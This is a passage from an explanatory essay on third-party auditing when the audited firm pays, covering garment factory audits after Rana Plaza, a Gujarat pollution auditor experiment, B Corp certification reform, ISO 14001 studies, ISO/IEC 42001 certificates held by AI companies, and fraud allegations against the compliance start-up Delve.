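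The other dispute went to court in 2015, when victims and their families brought a class action in Ontario against Loblaw and Bureau Veritas. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's case record, *Arati Rani Das, et al. v. George Weston Limited, et al* (2019), a judge dismissed the action in 2017, holding that the law of Bangladesh applied, that most of the claims had been filed too late under that law, and that the claims could not succeed anyway. The Court of Appeal agreed in December 2018, and the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in August 2019. The first judge had also ordered the plaintiffs to pay C$1,350,000 of Loblaw's legal costs and C$985,601.60 of Bureau Veritas's. The Court of Appeal cut these costs by 30%, to about C$1.6 million.

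According to Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party*, the Court of Appeal reasoned that any duty Bureau Veritas might owe to third parties such as the workers was no wider than what it had undertaken to do, and it had not undertaken to inspect the structure. Under this ruling, an auditor can reduce what it would lose if a false pass were exposed (L in the furniture-factory example) by promising less. A cheap, narrow audit then suits both the brand and the auditor, while the workers, who bear the risk, are not party to the contract.

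### What nearly 17,000 audits recorded

Short and colleagues obtained records of 16,795 audits conducted between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. These records are better evidence of how social auditors usually behave than two disasters are. About 70% of the audits were in China, and clothing was the largest identified industry. The auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per visit, using a checklist that included child labour, working hours, wages and safety.

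| Difference between audits | Change in violations recorded per audit |
|---|---|
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| The best-trained member has taken one more auditing course | 0.14 more |
| All-female team instead of all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | 0.43 more |
| The factory or an agent pays instead of the buyer | 0.55 fewer (8%) |
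| The visit is unannounced | 0.2 more, but possibly by chance |

More experienced teams also recorded more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Job-specific training helped, but a postgraduate degree made no detectable difference.

Such counts of recorded violations depend on the auditor as well as the factory. Suppose one factory breaks ten rules and its auditors record six, while another breaks eight and its auditors record seven. The second factory breaks fewer rules but has the worse report. Comparing factories that have lenient auditors with factories that have strict ones could therefore mislead in either direction.

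Short and colleagues deal with this by comparing each factory with itself. If a factory gets a shorter list of violations whenever a less trained team visits, permanent differences between factories cannot be the reason. They also adjust for the year, the size of the team and how many audits the factory has already had. The last adjustment is essential because the average number of violations fell from 9.1 at a factory's first audit to 5.0 at its fourth. Returning auditors appear only at later audits, so without the adjustment they would look more lenient than they are.

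The comparison also assumes that the auditing company did not send its best auditors to the worst factories. Its managers said that they assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader on each team, and several statistical checks showed no sign of bias. Still, the factory might have changed between visits in ways that the data do not capture. Nobody went back to count the true number of violations, so a longer list could sometimes mean a fussier auditor rather than a more accurate one. Short and colleagues call for randomised experiments to settle such doubts, and economists had already run one on pollution auditors in Gujarat.

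The 8% difference by payer is smaller than the bond-rating evidence might suggest. One likely reason is that buyers nearly always decided which factories the company would audit and who would pay, so the factories had little future business to offer. In a small group of audits under shared industry protocols, the factory may have chosen the auditor. Excluding these audits reduces the difference to about 6%, a change in the expected direction but too small to prove anything.

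A count of violations also treats them all alike. A locked exit and an inadequate first-aid kit each add one to the total, though only the locked exit is likely to kill people in a fire. If auditors paid by factories leave out half a violation per visit on average, how much this matters depends largely on which violations they leave out.

Some of these problems are cheap to fix. Buyers could insist on trained auditors and a new team for each audit. But the managers Short and colleagues interviewed said few clients tried to influence who was on the team, and several pointed out that sending the same auditor back saves time and money.

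### False payrolls and coached workers

The fall from 9.1 violations to 5.0 could mean that factories improved or that they learned how to pass audits. Factories can appear to comply with rules on working hours and wages without doing so, because auditors cannot watch a year of shifts and have to rely largely on records and interviews.

Double bookkeeping means keeping one payroll for the business and another for the auditor. Suppose a machinist works 70 hours a week at a flat $1 an hour and takes home $70. The rules allow 48 ordinary hours and up to 12 hours of overtime at double pay. The auditor's payroll shows 48 hours at $1 and 11 hours at $2, which adds up to the $70 she received. An auditor who checks only the pay slips sees a lawful week of 59 hours.

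The auditor can catch this by asking the machinist when she went home last night. That gives the managers a reason to coach her beforehand on what to answer. She may comply even if nobody threatens her, because the factory could lose the orders that pay her wages if she answers honestly.

Part of the evidence that factories deceive auditors is what auditors learn to look for. The company that Short and colleagues studied ran courses on detecting payroll manipulation. Managers of auditing firms told the researchers that experienced auditors can tell that a factory uses child labour even when the children are absent on the day of the audit. Auditing firms would be unlikely to teach these skills if the problem were rare, but we cannot infer from this how many factories falsify their records.

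Across all audits, unannounced visits found few more violations than announced ones. But when Short and colleagues excluded each factory's first audit, unannounced visits recorded about 8% more. This would be expected if managers who had been through an audit used the notice to prepare for the next. Some of that preparation may be honest, since a factory with three weeks' warning can repair its fire alarms, but managers can also lock the doors again and bring back child workers once the auditors have gone. Surprise visits are less effective against double bookkeeping, because a factory can keep a false payroll up to date all year.

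Including women on audit teams may also help. Social auditors told Short and colleagues that factories tend to have mostly female workers and male managers, and that the women talk more openly to female auditors. This might be one reason all-male teams recorded the fewest violations, though the data cannot separate it from other explanations, such as female auditors following the checklist more strictly.

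### The auditors' case

Auditors have a reasonable defence. They check what the client ordered against a standard somebody else wrote, and one or two people can inspect only so much in a visit. According to TÜV Rheinland, the German National Contact Point accepted that audit firms apply standards but do not set them. TÜV Rheinland also argued after the Rana Plaza collapse that the disaster showed the need for more independent inspection.

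The buyer's own orders can also make its code impossible to follow. A factory with 500 machinists who each need half an hour to sew a shirt can make 60,000 shirts in a 60-hour week. If a brand orders 70,000 for next week, each machinist must work 70 hours to fill the order, even if the brand's code forbids it. The managers can refuse the order, break the code openly, or break it and falsify the payroll. An honest auditor can report the 70 hours to the brand but cannot change the deadline the brand set.

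This defence works better for Bureau Veritas, which told its client about 30 violations at New Wave, than for RINA at Ali Enterprises. Purchasing pressure might explain why the Karachi factory economised on safety, but not why RINA certified that it met a safety standard.

The defence is also hard to reconcile with what brands tell the public. Doorey points out that a code of conduct is worthless unless the brand has some influence over its suppliers, yet the Ontario court praised Loblaw for having a code while holding that it had no control over New Wave and no responsibility for its workers. If the auditor is responsible only for its narrow brief and the brand is not responsible for the factory, nobody outside Bangladesh has a legal reason to act on a bad report.

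### The Bangladesh Accord

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which followed the collapse of Rana Plaza, was a legally binding agreement between brands and trade unions. The brands jointly funded the inspections. Inspectors examined the buildings themselves, and the Accord published their reports. Short and colleagues note that the retailers agreed to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on fire safety and structural improvements in their suppliers' factories.

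Several of these features directly address the failures at Rana Plaza. Anyone could read an Accord report, whereas New Wave's workers had no way of knowing that an auditor had photographed an extra storey above them. A brand that ignored its duties under the Accord would be breaking a contract, while Loblaw had been free to ignore 30 violations. A factory that cannot afford to strengthen its columns also has less reason to hide the cracks if its customers will help to pay for repairs.

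Brands still had an interest in keeping factories open. But many brands shared the cost of inspections, so the inspectors had more than one client. Unions and journalists could also check the published reports against the buildings.

The Accord changed the payer, the scope, the publicity and the legal duties all at once, so safer factories under it would not show that the change of payer was responsible. The Accord might have worked just as well if factories had paid into the same fund but had no say over the inspectors or the reports. It also covered only fire and building safety, so checking for false payrolls or coached workers was outside its engineers' remit.

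## An experiment in Gujarat that changed who pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that economists ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. They changed the rules for choosing and paying pollution auditors at some industrial plants and left the rules alone at others. They also had engineers measure the pollution again to check the auditors' work, whereas nobody rechecked the social auditors' counts of violations.

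### Audits that sold for less than they cost

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat took the state government to court for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste and sewage into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie funds evaluations of development programmes and helped pay for the experiment.) In response, the High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year.

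Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For all but the largest polluters, the auditor was a private firm certified by the board. A team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney gas, and sent the readings to the board. The court had foreseen a conflict of interest and added safeguards. Audit teams needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor that filed false reports.

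Even so, officials, auditors and plants all told the economists that the system produced unreliable information. The prices also suggested this. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the trade said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples.

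In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a 2013 report to 3ie, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also write that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit. This counts against the argument that strict raters can charge more, although the economists also found some evidence that a reputation for accuracy raised an auditor's price.

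The board distrusted the reports and gave them only a cursory review. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did nothing with them. According to a 2016 Harvard Kennedy School teaching case, the court refused in 2010 and told the board to put the data to "meaningful use".

### Four changes at 233 plants

The experiment covered all 473 plants needing a private firm's audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The economists picked 233 of them at random for a treatment group, where new rules applied in 2009 and 2010. The other 240, the control group, kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Because chance decided which plants got the new rules, any large difference that later appeared between the groups probably came from the rules.

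In the treatment group, the economists randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to accept. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever the auditor reported, from a central pool they had raised for the study. The plants paid the auditor nothing.

They also arranged backchecks of a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same place. These colleges were certified to audit only the largest polluters, so they could not compete with the auditors for these plants' business.

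In the second year, the economists added pay for accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. To score an auditor, they took the gap between its reading and the backcheck for each pollutant and divided it by that pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary. For example, biochemical oxygen demand, which measures how much oxygen the waste will use up in a river, had a standard deviation of about 200 milligrams per litre, so an auditor that reported 100 where the backcheck found 200 was half a standard deviation too low. Dividing by the standard deviation let them average errors in drain readings with errors in chimney readings.

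Duflo and colleagues argue that plants and auditors could have evaded most of these changes if each had been introduced alone. With a fixed fee but no backchecks, a plant could have paid the auditor a bribe on top of the fee. With backchecks but no random assignment, auditors could still have won work by being known as lenient. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had not covered the cost of taking the samples.

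### Readings just below the limit

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked plants in the control group, without warning the auditors. The economists could then compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both sets of rules.

The legal limit for dust and soot from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the control group reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it, or roughly 113 to 150 milligrams. Economists call this kind of clustering "bunching".

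The backchecks did not bunch as the audits did. Only 19% of them fell in the narrow band, and 59% were over the limit. Bunching in the audits alone would not prove dishonesty, because plants may spend just enough on filters to get under the limit, or a regulator friendly to industry may have set the limit slightly above what most plants emit. But in either case the backchecks would have bunched too.

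The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a narrow pass than to sample and document a very low reading. A very clean plant could therefore look no better in an audit than one that barely passed.

The pattern held across five water pollutants and three air pollutants. The economists' estimates imply the following figures:

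| Out of every 100 readings | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to backchecks | 56 | 62 |
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85 | 67 |
| False passes | 29 | 5 |

In the control group, 44 of every 100 readings should have shown a violation, and auditors passed 29 of those 44, or about two in three. In the treatment group they passed about one in seven. The new rules therefore cut false passes by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors in the treatment group still reported 39% of dust readings as just below the limit, while 14% of backchecks fell there.

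Of the 34 firms that worked in 2010, 15 audited plants in both groups. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings across the two groups, those from treatment plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. This gap does not seem to be the result of better auditors volunteering for the new scheme, which paid well. These firms evidently knew how to find violations and reported more of them when the rules changed.

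Two other weaknesses in the comparison seem less serious than they look. About three plants in ten filed no audit report in a given year, but the share was similar in both groups, and adjusting for the kinds of plants that failed to file barely changed the results. Plants also knew when the auditor was coming but not when the backcheck would be, so some may have switched on their filters just for the auditor. An honest auditor would then have recorded less pollution than the backcheck. The economists expect that, if anything, plants in the treatment group switched on their filters for the auditor more often, which would mean that reporting improved more than the measured results suggest.

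### The dirtiest plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the economists had pollution measured at plants in both groups, including plants that had not filed reports. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%.

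For biochemical oxygen demand, 0.21 standard deviations is about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, and backcheck readings averaged 191 at plants that did not send their waste on for further treatment. A plant could therefore make a cut of that size and still be far above the limit. This helps explain why the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

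Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest fifth or so of readings, and most of it was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average fall also depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimated fall from 0.21 standard deviations to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had a record of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

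The board's use of penalties explains why mainly the dirtiest plants reacted. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in under 10% of cases. When the reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. So a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. If the board had ignored every report, more accurate audits might have changed nothing at the plants, just as Bureau Veritas's report of 30 violations to Loblaw changed nothing at New Wave.

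At the same time, the economists tested extra government inspections in a larger sample of 961 plants. The extra visits raised the average from 1.4 to 3.1 inspections a year, and the board cited these plants for violations more than twice as often. But it did not impose significantly more of its costly penalties, such as closure or disconnection. According to preliminary results in the report to 3ie, pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, a drop that could be due to chance.

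One possible reason is that the board already knew who the worst polluters were, so random extra visits mostly turned up milder offenders whom it was unlikely to punish. According to a later summary of the economists' research grant on the website Grantome, extra inspections are a costly remedy because the board has to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

### Was it the payer or the backchecks?

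Duflo and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of the four changes because they introduced them as a package and had too few plants to test each one. Even testing only random assignment and backchecks, separately and together, would have left about 118 plants in each of four groups. In terms of the furniture-factory example, the economists lowered F and raised p at once, and either change might account for much of the effect.

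Some evidence suggests which parts of the reform mattered. When pay for accuracy began in 2010, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the treatment group rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to control plants. The bonus therefore probably helped, unless something else changed at the treatment plants at the same time. Backchecks also seem to have had a separate effect. In the control group, auditors who had recently had a reading backchecked became more accurate, presumably because they realised it could happen again. The economists call this evidence tentative.

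The researchers have no similar evidence for random assignment or the central pool. So the experiment strongly supports the whole package, and it supports checking and rewarding auditors somewhat better than it supports changing only who pays them.

The new fee was also nearly double what plants had been paying, but the extra 21,000 rupees per plant did not cover the additional cost of doing the work properly, which was about 26,000 rupees. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have improved audits much without monitoring, because auditors could have pocketed the extra money or passed it back to their clients.

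It also matters that pollution is easy to measure twice. An engineer can sample the same chimney ten days later and compare the result with the auditor's. Nobody can repeat an interview with a coached machinist in this way, and a second opinion on a company's management may differ from the first even if both assessors are honest. A central pool could pay for social audits or evaluations of AI models, but backchecks of that work would be slower and easier to dispute.

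The economists caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. Where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing, they suggest assigning the auditor for more than a year. They think reputation may restrain auditors better in markets with a few large firms, but add that recent American history shows reputation is not enough without regulation.

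Two years may also be too short to reveal how people learn to cheat a new system. Backcheckers, for example, might start colluding with auditors. This is one reason the economists advise against saving money with rare backchecks and enormous fines, even though the expected penalty could be the same. If an auditor's future depends on a single backcheck, the auditor has more to gain from a bribe and fewer people to pay off.

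### What it cost and what Gujarat kept

The report to 3ie estimates that doing the audits properly cost about $400 more per plant per year than the old system, and that the backchecks cost $180. The journal article, which also counts plants' spending on pollution-control equipment, estimates total costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300.

The benefits are much less certain than the costs of auditing. The economists found no good estimates of the harm these pollutants do in India, so they instead used the charges that China and Colombia levied on each unit of pollution. They call their figures far from definitive, and say in the report to 3ie that they cannot rule out that the scheme left society no better off.

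The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and backchecks in 2012, but the High Court did not consent until 2015. Since then, software has assigned the auditors, so neither officials nor plants can choose them, and plants have paid a fixed fee. 3ie found that by 2019 the board had still not introduced on-site backchecks, and its officials were reading through the audit reports instead. A former official said that the board had adopted only the feasible suggestions and left the rest for later.

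Gujarat therefore kept the parts of the package for which the experiment provides the least separate evidence. A plant can no longer replace a strict auditor, but it can still try to bribe the one it is assigned, and an official reading a report at a desk cannot tell whether anyone measured a plausible number at the chimney. The 80% fall in false passes is not a reliable guide to how well the audits work without backchecks.

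Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes, but in 2019 they still relied on plants to certify their own compliance. The national government has since created a class of registered private auditors through its Environment Audit Rules of August 2025. The National Productivity Council, a government body, will examine and register the auditors and monitor their performance, according to Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit*. In early 2026 the environment ministry allowed these auditors to visit plants and check that the plants comply with pollution rules. Hindustan Times' *Indian govt amends environmental guidelines to slash industrial red tape* reports that environmentalists fear this could give industry free rein.

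Three of the four economists have since worked with a colleague on a system that relies much less on visiting auditors. Devices in factory chimneys in Surat send the regulator live readings of dust and soot, so a plant gains little by running its filters only on the day of a visit. The economists studied 344 factories with these devices and chose half at random to join a market in which plants trade permits to pollute. J-PAL reports that the plants in the market cut their emissions by 20 to 30% relative to the others. Both groups had the devices, so the difference came from the market rather than from continuous monitoring. The market gives a plant a reason to cut pollution even if it is nowhere near dirty enough for the board to shut it down, but the market needs a trustworthy measure of each plant's emissions.

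## Certificates of good management: B Corp and ISO/IEC 42001

Many certificates depend on evidence that is much harder to recheck than a physical measurement, such as a chimney's emissions. The certifier reads a company's policies, looks through its records and asks its managers how they run things. B Corp status, which consumer brands print on their packaging, and ISO/IEC 42001, a certificate that several AI companies hold, both work largely this way. The rated company pays for both. Even a strict certifier can end up rewarding paper compliance if it sees mostly documents.

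### How a company became a B Corp

B Lab, an American non-profit, certifies companies as B Corps if they meet its social and environmental standards. According to B Lab UK's *B Lab publishes new B Corp standards, raising the bar for businesses*, almost 10,000 B Corps in 100 countries employ nearly a million workers. That is an average of about 100 workers per company.

Until B Lab replaced its standards in 2025, a company seeking certification first filled in an online questionnaire on five areas: governance, workers, community, environment and customers. It needed 80 points out of a nominal 200, with no minimum in any one area, according to Linklaters' *B Lab updates B Corp certification requirements and makes significant changes*. B Lab's analysts then asked for documents to support some of the answers, and could lower the score if the documents were inadequate. The company had to repeat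 the process every three years.

*Evolving B Corp Certification*, by the law firm A&L Goodbody, describes the old certification as contingent on self-reporting. That is a little harsh, since B Lab did check some answers, but most of the evidence came from the company. For example, an analyst in another city could read the overtime policy in a staff handbook but could not tell whether managers followed it.

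B Corps also pay B Lab an annual fee that rises with their revenue. Under the old system, B Lab wrote the standard, judged the companies and collected fees from those that passed. If B Lab failed a company at recertification, it lost that company's fee.

### How a points total hides a weak area

Suppose a coffee roaster buys organic beans, runs on solar power and gives generously to local charities, but pays its staff badly and gives them unpredictable shifts. A printing company is decent at everything and outstanding at nothing. They might score as follows:

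| Area | Coffee roaster | Printing company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 15 | 15 |
| Workers | 3 | 16 |
| Community | 24 | 15 |
| Environment | 30 | 16 |
| Customers | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 82 | 77 |
| Result with a pass mark of 80 | Pass | Fail |
| Result with a minimum of 10 in each area | Fail | Pass |

The roaster passes because its points for solar panels make up for its low score on treatment of staff, even though the panels do nothing for its workers. If B Lab had split the 200 points evenly among the five areas, a company could have passed with full marks in two areas and none in the other three.

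The questionnaire also gave points mainly for good practices, so the roaster's bad treatment of workers showed up as points it didn't earn. A company that did nothing in particular for its workers could score about the same in that area as one that harmed them. B Lab published each company's scores by area, so a shopper could have looked up the roaster's 3, but the logo on the bag was the same for every B Corp.

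### Why Dr. Bronner's left

The best-known critic of this system was Dr. Bronner's, an American soap company. It had been a B Corp since 2015 and claimed the highest score to date, 206.7, according to ASI Central's *Dr. Bronner’s Drops B Corp Certification, Sparking Debate* (2025). In June 2022 it joined other B Corps in an open letter calling for reform. Progressive Grocer's *Dr. Bronner’s Soap Brand to Dump B Corp Certification* reports that in January 2023 the company told B Lab privately that it would probably leave if the standards weren't updated by 2024. In February 2025 it announced that it would let its certificate lapse that September.

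In its statement, Dr. Bronner's objected to B Lab's certification of Unilever Australia and Nespresso in 2022 and Nestlé Health Sciences in 2023. It argued that B Lab was neither protecting the certificate's integrity nor preventing companies from using it to mislead consumers. B Lab replied that it had been working to strengthen the standards, according to FoodPrint's *Dr. Bronner's dumped its B Corp certification. Was it the right move?*. In its *FAQs*, B Lab denies changing its standards to accommodate large companies, which it says generally have to answer more and harder questions than small companies.

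The dispute does not show that B Lab certified a company that fell short of its standard. If Nespresso fairly earned its 80 points, B Lab applied its own rule correctly, and the dispute is over whether the rule was a good one. B Lab's fees rise with revenue, which makes a multinational a valuable client. But B Lab also had a reason besides money to want multinationals, because it aims to change how business treats people and the planet, and one multinational can employ as many people as hundreds of average B Corps.

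Dr. Bronner's departure also shows a weakness in the argument that careful firms will pay for a strict certificate. A pass-or-fail certificate gives its best holders the least reason to stay. Suppose three companies deserve scores of 200, 120 and 80, but shoppers see only the logo. They will treat each company as average, or about 133. The best company gets too little credit and may leave, which lowers the average to 100. The company that deserves 120 then gets too little credit and may leave too. One departure is not evidence that this is happening to B Corps, and ASI Central found that other B Corps had mixed reactions to Dr. Bronner's decision.

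### Minimum requirements instead of a total

B Lab published its new standards on 8 April 2025, after a consultation that began in December 2020 and drew more than 26,000 pieces of feedback. According to Pioneers Post's *B Corp launches new standards as ‘complete reimagining’ of certification of businesses* (2025), companies must now meet requirements in each of seven areas, so strength in one can no longer make up for weakness in another. The trade magazine Just Food lists the areas as purpose and governance, climate action, human rights, treatment of workers, wider environmental impact, equity and inclusion, and dealings with governments and joint work with others.

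The requirements vary with a company's size, sector and region. A company also completes a risk assessment, which determines how many extra checks it must pass, according to B Lab Australia's *The new B Corp Standards are here, and they mean (better) business*. Every company needs a climate plan that supports limiting global warming to 1.5°C, and larger companies must also include their greenhouse gas emissions and scientifically validated targets. Companies must adopt fair wage practices and take account of workers' feedback. The Grocer reports that they will have to show improvement after three years and again after five.

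These rules would stop the coffee roaster from using solar panels to make up for bad pay. They do less about paper compliance, because a company can write a climate plan without cutting its emissions. The later milestones should help if B Lab insists on results and not just longer plans. Minimums also give a company that has met them no reason to do more, whereas under the old system it could at least publish a higher score.

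Dr. Bronner's (2025) called the new standards a great improvement but still not enough to prevent greenwashing, which is marketing that makes a company look greener than it is.

B Lab also now leaves it to an outside assurance provider to decide whether a company meets the standards and what happens if it doesn't. A European Union directive on green marketing requires verification of companies' sustainability claims. According to The Grocer, B Lab hopes that separating rule-writing from enforcement will answer the criticism that it is too soft on companies that break the rules. Linklaters advised companies that wanted to use the B Corp label on products sold in the EU to certify under the new standards before 27 September 2026.

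This separation gives B Lab less reason to go easy on a large company. But the assurance provider also needs clients. If companies can choose their assurer, a strict one could lose business, as a strict pollution auditor did in Gujarat.

### Do certified firms behave better?

Companies that already behave well find it easier to get certified, so simply comparing certified companies with others shows little about whether certification improves them. Suppose that 20 of a region's 100 factories pollute very little, and only those 20 apply for an environmental certificate. The certified factories will be much cleaner than the rest even if the certificate changes nothing. This problem, called selection, is especially severe for B Corps, because the assessment picks out companies that already have the practices it covers.

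Researchers have studied the problem more thoroughly for ISO 14001, an environmental standard that resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in design. ISO 14001 requires a site to set up a management system, with an environmental policy, goals, plans and regular reviews, but sets no limit on pollution. The site also chooses its own certifier, as Nemati (2019) notes.

*The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed 116 Swedish manufacturers over 12 years, 66 with a management system based on the standard and 50 without one. It accounted for improvements that firms had made before adopting the system, to avoid crediting them to certification. It found no statistically significant differences between the certified and uncertified firms in six environmental areas. With so few firms, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one.

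Selection can also work in the opposite direction. In data on more than 80,000 Mexican facilities, plants that environmental regulators had recently fined were more likely to get certified, perhaps because they had a reputation to repair. After these plants were certified, regulators fined them as often as similar plants without a certificate.

Other studies find some benefit. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2016) examined American factories that make transport equipment, using a statistical method meant to separate the effect of certification from the reasons factories seek it. Certification reduced toxic releases among the top 10% of polluters. As in Gujarat, the dirtiest plants seem to have had the most to gain from attending to their pollution. Among 583 listed companies in 46 countries, adopting the standard also contributed to lower carbon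 emissions relative to company size.

The mixed results make more sense if certified sites differ in how seriously they take the standard. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) compared the environmental performance of certified and uncertified facilities, and separated the certified ones by how well they had implemented the standard. Certified facilities as a whole performed no better than uncertified ones, and neither did those that had implemented the standard poorly. Only those that had implemented it well did better, and an outsider can't identify them from the certificate alone.

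Yin and Schmeidler (2008), in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental* *Outcomes?*, asked American certificate holders directly how far they had built the standard into daily work. They sent a survey to 3,196 holders in 2005 and 2006 and analysed 356 responses. Each site rated itself on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a very large extent):

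| How far the site had built ISO 14001 into daily operations | Share of sites |
|---|---|
| To a large or very large extent | about 40% |
| To a medium extent or less | about 32% |
| With few or no efforts (included in the row above) | almost 11% |

The true share of sites that made little effort is probably higher than 11%. The respondents were the sites' own environmental managers, who had reason to make the system look good. Only about one in eight certificate holders replied, and managers who had ignored the standard since getting the certificate would be less likely to fill in a long survey about it.

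Sites that had built the standard into daily work reported more environmental improvement, but the correlation was fairly weak, at 0.30. It was slightly stronger, at 0.37, for sites that had set clear performance goals and measured their progress, which ISO 14001 does not require. Yin and Schmeidler had meant to check these self-reported improvements against the government's records of toxic releases, but most sites did not give the identification number needed to do so.

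Even among certified sites, managers who implement a standard thoroughly may be the kind who would have reduced pollution anyway. This selection effect could account for much of the good implementers' advantage in both studies. The poor implementers, however, show fairly clearly that a site can hold the certificate without changing much.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to companies that develop or use AI. The company defines which products and activities the system covers, writes an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. It assesses the risks of its AI and the possible effects on people and society, then chooses measures to deal with them, guided by a list in the standard. It must then monitor whether these measures work, audit itself and have senior managers review the results, and it must correct any faults.

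The certifier's audit has two stages. Auditors first read the company's documents and decide whether it is ready for the second stage. They then interview staff and examine a sample of records to check whether the company follows its own system. If they find a fault, such as a missed risk assessment, the company has to correct it. A certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors check part of the system in a surveillance visit at least once a year, and do a fuller audit before renewal.

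An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a developer's management system, not the safety of its models. Suppose developer A's policy requires a committee to review any model that can complete more than 30% of a set of hacking tasks. Its new model completes 60%, and the committee approves the release and records its reasons. Developer B's model completes 5%, but B has no written policy and keeps no record of its tests. An auditor could certify A and refuse B, although A's model is far more dangerous. The auditor would have applied the standard correctly, because the standard sets no limit on a model's hacking ability.

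In January 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had received the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system (Anthropic, 2025). It called the certificate independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, which is close to what the standard covers. Anthropic also hoped the certificate would assure the public of its "strong commitment to AI safety", but an audit of procedures cannot measure commitment.

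Google Cloud also holds a certificate for its management system, but makes a stronger claim, telling customers that the certificate gives further assurance that its AI services meet industry standards for "quality, safety, and ethical considerations". A customer could easily take this to mean that somebody had tested the services and found them safe. The business software company Salesforce holds a certificate for three named products, Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI. It is worth checking which products a certificate covers, because the company may also sell others that it doesn't.

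### Who checks the certifier

AI developers pay their certifiers and can usually choose among several. An accreditation body is supposed to keep the certifiers honest. Schellman, which certified Anthropic, is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American body that assesses whether certifiers are competent and impartial. Accreditors review a certifier's procedures and files and watch some of its auditors at work.

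Accreditation gives a certifier more to lose from a false pass, because a certifier that lost its accreditation could lose most of its clients at once. L in the furniture-factory example would then be very large, but p, the chance of exposure, may still be small. An accreditor can check an audit's file to see whether the auditor followed the procedure, but it does not usually repeat the work to see whether the findings were true. Certifiers also pay the accreditor, so this is another rated-firm-pays arrangement.

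Approving auditors in advance may not do much to prevent false passes. In Gujarat, the state regulator had certified the pollution auditors whom the backchecks caught giving them.

### SOC 2 reports and the accusations against Delve

Companies that store other firms' data often have to produce a SOC 2 report before a large customer will sign a contract. SOC 2 is a framework from the professional body for American accountants for reporting on security and related matters such as privacy and confidentiality. The result is an accountant's opinion, not a certificate, though people in the software business often say "SOC 2 certified".

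If a company promises to cut off departing employees' access within a day, a Type 1 report covers whether it had designed a suitable procedure on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the procedure worked over several months, for example by picking 20 employees who left and checking when each one lost access. A Type 2 report therefore protects much better against paper compliance, provided the auditor really does the tests.

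Collecting the evidence is tedious, and start-ups have built software to speed it up. The software supplies template policies, gathers records from the customer's systems and passes them to an auditor. Delve, one of these start-ups, was backed by the investor Y Combinator and valued at $300 million when it was publicly accused of fraud in 2026.

Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that an anonymous writer accused Delve of generating identical audit reports, fabricating evidence of security controls and passing work to unaccredited firms overseas. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the writer also accused Delve of sending customers to audit firms that simply approved the reports. The accusations covered both SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an information security standard.

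Delve disputed the claims and said the reports looked alike because the industry uses standard templates. Both outlets treat the public accusations as allegations, and neither establishes that Delve fabricated anything. They do establish that companies holding reports prepared through Delve had to decide whether they could still rely on them.

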